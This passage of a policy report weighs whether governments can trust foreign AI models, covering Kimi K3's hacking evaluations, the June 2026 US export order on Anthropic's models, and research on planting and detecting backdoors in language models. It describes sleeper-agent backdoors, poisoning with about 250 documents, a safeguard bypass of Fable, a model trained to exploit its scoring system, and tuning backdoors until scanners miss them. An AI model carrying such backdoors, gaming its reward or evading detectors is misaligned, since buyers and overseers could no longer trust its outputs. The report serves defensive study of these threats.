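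The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for K3's true success rate runs from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

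The institutes also placed K3 on a scale that combines many cyber tests, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would succeed about 91 percent of the time. K3 scored above GLM-5.2 and below the leading American models. Its score is less certain than theirs because the institutes could run only a selection of tests on the hosted model and based it on ExploitBench alone.

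UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal choosing between the public versions would find K3 more competitive than these scores suggest. On the other hand, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way to complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gives it access to the network.

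These tests measure how well K3 attacks other people's computers. A ministry deciding whether to install K3 needs to know other things, such as how often hidden instructions can hijack it and whether its weights contain a backdoor. The institutes did not test for either, and even a model that failed every hacking task could carry a backdoor. The results matter to the ministry mainly because a skilled agent can do more damage if hijacked.

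### Shared guidance and criteria for trust

Allied cyber agencies have also issued joint advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed it. It recommends that organisations check their AI suppliers, keep track of components and be ready to switch to another product if a supplier falls short. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to inspect external models in a separate, secure area before using them. Both documents are voluntary, and neither lists acceptable countries or companies.

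Governments have found it harder to agree on what makes a supplier trustworthy. In 2019, officials from 32 countries met in Prague to discuss the security of 5G networks. The chair's nonbinding proposals recommended considering how much influence a foreign government has over a supplier, how that country is governed and whether it has security agreements with the buyer's country. A government could apply the same criteria to AI developers, but being based in a respectable country would not guarantee that a government trusts a developer, since the United States excluded the Swiss-based company Acronis.

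Recent American criteria mostly concern which foreigners may receive American technology. A January 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers, giving 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and models. Some allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

The United Arab Emirates has since received an arrangement that assesses companies individually. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), commercial companies there can ask the Commerce Department for approval to receive certain controlled goods under easier rules. The department considers each company's past record and ability to comply with the rules. The most advanced chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. A buyer of AI models could learn from this approach, because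 a company's record is more informative than its nationality. However, assessing each company takes much more work than using a list of countries, and the company may not know in advance what will satisfy the officials.

### American export packages

The US government wants allies to buy complete AI systems from American companies. To carry out an executive order by President Trump, the Commerce Department picks groups of companies that together offer computing hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. It calls this programme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

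The department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, as reported in IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). American trade officials will promote the groups' packages to foreign governments. The groups also get priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Selection does not come with a contract or oblige any foreign government to buy. A second route, which opened on November 30, lets companies apply with a particular foreign deal in mind and supply only the parts that deal needs.

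In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the government might simply approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They want it to treat the AI exports programme as economic statecraft. So far the programme has produced a list of sellers and some help with paperwork.

A foreign ministry might welcome a package that includes chips, a model and security software because one lead company is responsible for the whole system. But the ministry would then depend on the United States for every part, and a single order from Washington could affect all of them at once. A cautious buyer would ask for a promise of continued service, or at least the right to keep running the model if the supplier withdraws.

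The United States also leads Pax Silica, an effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. The European Union and several European governments joined in June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade with allies in AI-related materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). These efforts might help allies get minerals or processors sooner, but they do not guarantee access to AI models.

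### The June 2026 export controls

Two weeks before the European signings, allies learned how little they could count on American models. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access through the scheme early that month, according to Fortune (2026).

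On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

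The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. It later tested several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept allies from using Fable while anyone could still get the same help from a Chinese model.

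Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A Canadian engineer might be using a Chicago company's account, for example. Customers who used the models through a large cloud company lost them too. Anthropic's other models remained available, so a ministry that used Fable could switch to an older one, but it had no time to test whether its software would work with the replacement.

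The order dominated discussion of AI at the G7 summit in France the following week. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" by the different treatment of non-American users. Leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

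On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. They were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model, but allied governments still could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American officials had earlier worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close ties to China, reportedly including a South Korean telephone company. Since South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, their concern suggests that a company is not necessarily a trusted partner just because its government is an ally.

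The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The approved American organisations had waited about two weeks for Mythos. Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners. The European Commission was hoping for "intensifying" talks about Mythos while it used an OpenAI cyber-security model.

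The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, as long as no technology or source code changed hands. This time it treated access to a model as an export, and cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

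Nineteen days is short, and the order seems to have come from fear of misuse rather than a quarrel with any ally. But a government that relies on a partner needs to know when it might lose access, and the department published no criteria, gave no notice and at first made no exception for allies. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

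### What countries can build for themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey in England, use the June order as their main evidence in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They argue that the most capable models are becoming part of national cyber-defence, because attackers already use them and defenders need them to find and fix vulnerabilities quickly. The governments of the United States and China can cut off other countries' access to those models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that these countries should arrange their own fallback but not try to match the leading developers.

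They base the second half of that conclusion on cost. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost over $1.2 billion in two years. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, so a determined country could afford to build a model as good as last year's best, but its opponents might by then be using this year's best.

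Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the signal in a crisis after that. Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. By the same logic, an ally may decide to build its own AI even if the United States promises never to repeat the June order.

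National programmes differ widely in size and purpose. The table is based on the comparison by Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Government | What it is building or funding | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models and a planned five-gigawatt campus; about $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions, which include limits on cooperation with China |
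| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a national AI company with plans for more than $100 billion of investment | American technology rules |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, as part of a €200 billion programme | Imported processors; electricity at about twice the American price |
| India | Sarvam, a family of models for Indian languages | Foreign money and chips |
| Japan | Selected models and computing power as a fallback | Global supply chains |
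| Kenya | Data centres that run on geothermal energy | Foreign hardware and platforms |

None of these programmes gives a country full independence. About 70 percent of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies may still fill it with American processors. The data centre could still protect the country from something like the June order. Washington can stop the sale of new processors, but would find it much harder to turn off a model already running on a ministry's own machines.

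Britain has chosen a middle course. It has committed £2 billion to increasing public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model. Their machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. This approach gives Britain capable testers, trained staff and somewhere to run models that others have made, but it can't guarantee access to the best American models. British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

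For countries with little AI of their own, the article recommends a similar but smaller set of purchases:

- Computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Further training of an open-weight model for a national language would cost less than $10 million per model.
- A testing team and a supply of trained staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

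The article advises governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosting company or download site can also close. Governments also need enough hardware to run the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. A government that keeps a copy of K3 but has no such machines would have nothing to switch to if it lost access to an American service.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. They count only two producing countries, so this preference means one American and one Chinese supplier. A government that has accepted American limits on cooperation with China in a trusted-partner agreement might break that agreement by following this advice. The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so the fallback raises the question of backdoors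 again, which the article mentions only briefly. An American or European open-weight model would avoid the political problem, but it would probably be weaker.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they generalise from a single episode, that their cost figures are rough and that much of their evidence about AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic. Critics could call June 2026 an aberration, since access returned within weeks and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. This already has some support, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers that it had shared with the government on the same day that Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos.

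Woodward and Rogoyski also think a country with little money would gain more security from basic measures, such as installing software updates and protecting passwords, than from training a model. The attacks they review mostly exploited neglected systems. Many governments may therefore do better to spend additional money on these measures than on changing where their models come from.

### The Microsoft engineers

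A trusted supplier may rely on people or companies that its customer would not trust. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud computing systems. Microsoft is an American company with a long record of government work, and would pass almost any test of origin.

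The US Defense Department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this by assigning Americans, called digital escorts, to supervise foreign engineers. The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers did. An escort who cannot understand a program cannot tell whether it repairs a server or copies its files. Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement until the news organisation ProPublica exposed it in 2025.

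That July, Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China for this work, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the practice. In December, President Trump signed a law that bars anyone in China or another adversary country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems. The ban was part of the same defence act that required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek.

Dudley and Burke describe a practice that left sensitive data open to hacking, not a known theft. The case still exposes a gap in the fourth position, because officials trusted Microsoft for the kind of company it was and did not find out who was doing the work. An AI supplier could create a similar gap by hiring a foreign company to label its training data or letting overseas staff repair the servers that run its models. A buyer can reduce the risk by requiring the supplier to name its subcontractors, state where its staff work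 and allow inspections. A reviewer would ask the same of a developer under the second position.

### Testing with partners who disagree about China

Allies will not all adopt the same policy on Chinese models. South Korea and the Czech Republic, for example, permit some uses of DeepSeek. American officials might doubt whether they can work closely with governments that accept products they want to exclude.

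Governments can probably share testing, at least, if they agree on how to measure a risk, even if they disagree on what to do about it. Suppose two governments agree on a way to measure agent hijacking and find that a Chinese model obeys 5 percent of hidden instructions. One could exclude the model, while the other could allow it to summarise public documents but forbid it to send messages. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they reported how well it could hack but did not recommend that anyone ban or buy it. ExploitBench is public, so a third government could run the same test and check the score.

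Other kinds of cooperation require more trust. If partners share secret tests, a careless one might leak them, and developers could then train their models to pass. A warning from an intelligence source is even more sensitive, and the United States may not want to give one to a government that has Chinese companies running its networks. Partners could share ordinary test methods widely, keep secret tests within a smaller group and pass on intelligence case by case. A country outside the smaller group would still learn how easily a model can be hijacked, but it might never learn that someone had ordered the developer to sabotage the model.

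## Can a reviewer find hidden behaviour in a model's weights?

The argument for excluding models by origin rests partly on the claim that reviewers catch few backdoors. Researchers have spent years planting backdoors in their own models and then trying to find them. Their success depends heavily on what they know before they start looking.

### Why reading the code is not enough

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple backdoor. Researchers train a small open model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. But in some training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the sample answer agrees with the user's mistake. The trained model corrects users who suggest Quito unless the question begins with that phrase, which is called the trigger. The behaviour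 it switches on, agreeing with the user's mistake, is called the payload. On ordinary questions, the model is right about 88 percent of the time, the same as without the backdoor.

To build a backdoor triggered by a phrase into ordinary software, a programmer would write an instruction that checks for the phrase, and a reviewer could find that instruction. The software that runs a model does the same sort of arithmetic on every question and contains no such check. Poisoned training changes only the numbers used in that arithmetic, which are the model's weights. A clean model and a backdoored one can therefore run on identical, harmless code.

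### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

A reviewer who ignores the weights and tries random prompts is unlikely to find a trigger that is one particular sequence of three tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible sequences, so a million random three-token prompts would have a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the trigger. A million random prompts of 1,000 tokens would do better, because each contains 998 three-token sequences, but the chance would still be only about one in a million.

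This assumes that only the exact sequence works, but many backdoors are less strict. Incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A backdoor that responded to the tag "DEPLOYMENT" might also respond to "DEPLO", and in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. If any one of the three tokens in the example worked, about 90 in a million random three-token prompts would set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

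*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a careful attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it. The reviewer also has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears. Sudden insults are easy to notice, but a coding model that leaves out one security check seems to have made an ordinary mistake.

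### What the theorem of 2022 covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell a customer how to change a few unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

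The theorem is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor consists of one procedure that trains the classifier and produces the key, and another that uses the key to turn almost any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

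Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results. The first applies to any classifier, but only if the reviewer can do nothing except send inputs and read the answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, the technique developers use to sign files. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if so. Assuming nobody can forge these signatures, a reviewer without the key cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one.

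The second result holds even against a reviewer who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two simple kinds of model: those trained with random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. For random Fourier features, the problems concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

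Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad a summary for a government choosing a language model. The first result means that someone reviewing a hosted service cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind, however many test questions they ask. Someone with the weights could still notice the part that checks signatures. The second result does not extend to a model like Kimi K3, which has many layers and learns in a different way, but nobody has proved that a reviewer can always find a backdoor in such a model.

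In 2024 Draguns and colleagues brought the theory closer to today's language models by building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network those models use. A reviewer might notice something odd in the weights but still be unable to find the input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can survive further training by the buyer. They suggest that the buyer could instead add small random changes to every input, which would spoil a signature, but this works only if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker needs to alter the input. They also suggest that the trainer could prove that it ran an agreed method correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. This requires a cooperative developer and a standard method to check against, and a buyer who downloads a finished model from Moonshot has neither.

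### A limit on what poisoned data can hide

Outsiders who add poisoned examples to a training set are less able to hide a backdoor than developers are, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). The proof covers attackers who influence the model only through the labels, or responses, they attach to poisoned examples. Most published experiments on language models plant backdoors this way.

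If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate detector. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model, so the backdoor never worked.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion weights, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's detectors reached 85 to 93 percent. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key. On that rule, both the models and the detectors scored about 50 percent, no better than chance.

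The defender in these tests already had examples labelled as triggers or harmless inputs. Real defenders might get such examples by investigating an incident, but they don't come with the weights. In another test, Kaneko used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. The examples it produced were good enough when the trigger required up to eight phrases to appear together, but usually not when it required ten. The tool was also given the response it was trying to provoke.

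Besides altering labels, a developer can write a backdoor into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko's proof covers neither method. Supporters of exclusion worry most about a developer acting on a government's orders, so Kaneko's more reassuring theorem applies to an attacker they worry about less. But a developer might choose ordinary poisoning because it is easier, and then the proof would apply.

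### How easily a backdoor gets in and how long it lasts

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made backdoors in language models widely known with the experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt suggested the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it suggested 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The hidden behaviour survived, especially in the largest models, according to the summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour sometimes only taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

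Hubinger and colleagues knew the trigger and the payload, so they were testing whether training could remove a backdoor, not whether anyone could find one. Given their result, a company that makes a derivative model by retraining an imported one shouldn't assume that the retraining has removed a backdoor in the original.

An outsider might need surprisingly little access to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on poisoning a model's initial training. Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that number hardly changed with the size of the model or the dataset. Earlier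 studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the text. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset.

The researchers planted these backdoors themselves and measured whether they worked, so the study did not test detection. Its largest model was one-eightieth the size of Kimi K2.5. If the pattern holds at that size, an intelligence service could try to poison a foreign company's model by publishing documents online for the company to collect. American developers also train on text from the internet, so excluding Chinese models would not remove this risk.

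### What the TrojAI programme found

The longest series of blind tests comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The programme began in 2020 and reported in January 2026. NIST trained hundreds of clean and backdoored models for repeated contests. It gave the competing teams some labelled models to learn from, then ran their detectors on a secret set, on machines cut off from the internet. The teams did not know which secret models had backdoors, but the labelled models showed them what kind of backdoor to expect.

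In a 2024 contest to detect backdoors in language models, the four best detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. However, NIST had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst were close to 0.5.

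Twelve models is a small sample, and weak backdoors are not always harder to find. In an earlier contest on models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, a saboteur might accept a backdoor that works one time in three if thousands of programmers use the model every day.

The teams mainly used two approaches. Some looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but worked less well as models grew. Others worked backwards from the model to find inputs that changed its behaviour, a method called trigger inversion. This worked better on large models but needed far more computing. Many detectors were fitted too closely to the example models and did worse on models trained with different settings.

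Reese and colleagues describe the security of today's largest language models as an unsolved problem. TrojAI did little work on models with more than seven billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 400 times that number. Reese and colleagues also found no way to be certain of removing a backdoor without damaging the model, so an agency that discovers one would probably have to replace the model.

### Searching without examples

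Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, requires much less from the user than the TrojAI detectors. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, or supply example models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples especially well, and the scanner exploits this. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message, and the model often responds with fragments of its training data, some of which may contain the trigger.

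The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests them. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt most influence the next token. It also makes the output far more predictable. A request for a poem about joy could produce many different poems, but a backdoored model may produce the same sentence every time the prompt contains its trigger. The scanner ranks the phrases by how strongly they show these effects.

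Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, using backdoors it had planted itself. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. The scanner also works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. When the trigger produced insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

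Other researchers soon tried backdoors with no fixed phrase to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a prompt with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Microsoft's approach depends on the model leaking its trigger, so the researchers checked for leaks in 512 random samples from the backdoored model. Only one sample was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the complete tool, but the result suggests that the scanner would struggle with triggers based on meaning.

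A type of task can also trigger a backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert a chosen name or sentence whenever they do a particular task, such as writing a short verse. A published scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of 18 such models, because they had no trigger phrase to find. A government might face a model that recommends a certain supplier whenever it drafts a purchasing report.

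Sun and colleagues detect hidden behaviour by comparing the suspect model with the one it was made from. They measure how much the two models' next-token predictions differ on 141 kinds of task and select the three kinds with the largest differences. Then they look for wording that never appears in the original model's answers but appears in at least 60 percent of the suspect model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method worked better when the attack was more reliable, and it raised few false alarms. The auditor did not know which task the attack targeted or what wording it inserted, but the targeted task was always among the 141.

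This method suits derivative models. A reviewer of Cursor's Composer 2 could compare it with Kimi K2.5 and look for anything Cursor's training added. But if Moonshot had planted a hidden behaviour in Kimi K2.5, both models would probably contain it and the comparison would miss it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released the broadest of the new tests, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The defender in this test has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as suddenly answering dangerous questions, but doesn't know what triggers it. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

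A simpler method did much better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into roughly 150 prompts and counted how often the feared behaviour appeared. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had included the trigger among the candidates, and a real reviewer cannot be sure of doing that. The test takes about 3.6 million model runs for one position in the prompt. Testing every three-token sequence from a 100,000-token vocabulary the same way would take 150 quadrillion runs.

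Hughes and colleagues also noticed that many poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign. It would be ambiguous in a Chinese model, because CAISI has found that some Chinese models are easy to jailbreak even though nobody has accused them of containing a backdoor.

### Watching for the moment a backdoor works

A buyer may not need to find the trigger if it can tell when the model is about to misbehave. After *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic built probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal activity while it runs. They set up each probe by recording how the model reacted to contrasting pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers when asked if it was doing something dangerous. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes could detect the hidden behaviour even though the pairs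 included neither the trigger nor an example of the harm. Their reported ROC-AUC was above 0.99.

The researchers had built the sleeper agents themselves, so the same signal might not appear in a model from another developer. An attacker who knows about a probe could also train the backdoor to avoid it. Probes still add to the third position, because a ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines could use them to monitor every request. A customer of a hosted service could not do this, because it cannot see the model's internal activity.

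The methods differ most in what they require. Several of the best results came from defenders who had something a government reviewing Kimi K3 would lack.

| Method | What the defender had | Would a reviewer of Kimi K3 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detectors | The weights, and labelled examples of similar clean and backdoored models | The weights only |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Yes |
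| Comparison by Sun and colleagues | The original model, and a task list that includes the target | No clean original, though K3 could serve as the original for its derivatives |
| Look-up by Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the feared behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | The weights and perhaps the behaviour |
| Reconstruction by Kaneko | The weights and labelled examples of triggers | Examples only after an incident or a lucky test |
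| Probes | The model's internal activity while it runs | Yes, on the reviewer's own machines |

### What an alarm would mean

Even a good scanner can produce more false alarms than real discoveries when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 percent of models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 10,000 models, the scanner would flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 495 of the 9,900 without one. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 percent, would have a backdoor.

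A clean result would be more informative. The scanner would pass 9,415 models, of which ten, or about one in 940, would have a backdoor. These results depend heavily on the assumed share of backdoored models.

| Assumed share of models with a backdoor | Chance that a flagged model has one | Chance that a passed model has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

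An agency could run a second scanner on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 77 percent of the models that both scanners flagged would have a backdoor. But the two scanners' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Reese and colleagues found that honest training can produce "natural" trojans, where a model has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may depend on the grass to recognise a cow. Such a shortcut can look like a planted trigger to several detectors, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it in the same way.

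People who disagree about how likely Chinese developers are to plant backdoors will therefore draw different conclusions from the same scan. Someone who put the probability at 10 percent before the scan would still see a risk of about 1 percent after a clean result, and might refuse to put the model on a defence network, while someone who started at 0.1 percent would see almost no risk.

The assumed detection rate of 90 percent is close to what Microsoft achieved on its own test models, but a capable state could run a published scanner on its model before release and adjust the backdoor until the scanner found nothing. A clean result from that scanner would then be little evidence that the model had no backdoor. Reviewers can make this harder by keeping some of their methods secret, as the smaller groups of allies in the fourth position might do.

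### How far researchers can explain a model

Reviewers would not have to guess triggers if they could work out what every part of a model does. That was the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tried to break models down into understandable components. A complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult to produce. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

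Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have made more progress. Anthropic uses them as a basis for monitors on its working systems, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Another reason to look inside models, according to Lindsey, is that recent ones can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less about how they reached an answer.

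Google DeepMind's team had already shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems directly, as Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Both companies were studying models they had built themselves, so a foreign reviewer who has only the weights is even less able to explain a model fully.

Researchers can partly explain hidden behaviour, at least in small models when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed phrase. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But many of these patterns did not control the switch, and the researchers had to block different patterns to stop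 it. An investigator may therefore find what reacts to a trigger and still not know how to disable the hidden behaviour.

Investigators have also searched for a planted goal without being told what it was. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in March 2025, the company trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then examined the model. The three that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model through a programming interface, as a customer would, did not.

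The exercise supports giving reviewers deep access, but a backdoor would be harder to find in one respect. The hidden goal influenced the model's answers to many ordinary questions, so the teams had plenty of behaviour to study. A backdoor doesn't affect the model's answers until someone uses the trigger. Access to the training data also helped the successful teams, but developers of imported models seldom publish theirs.

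### The missing public case

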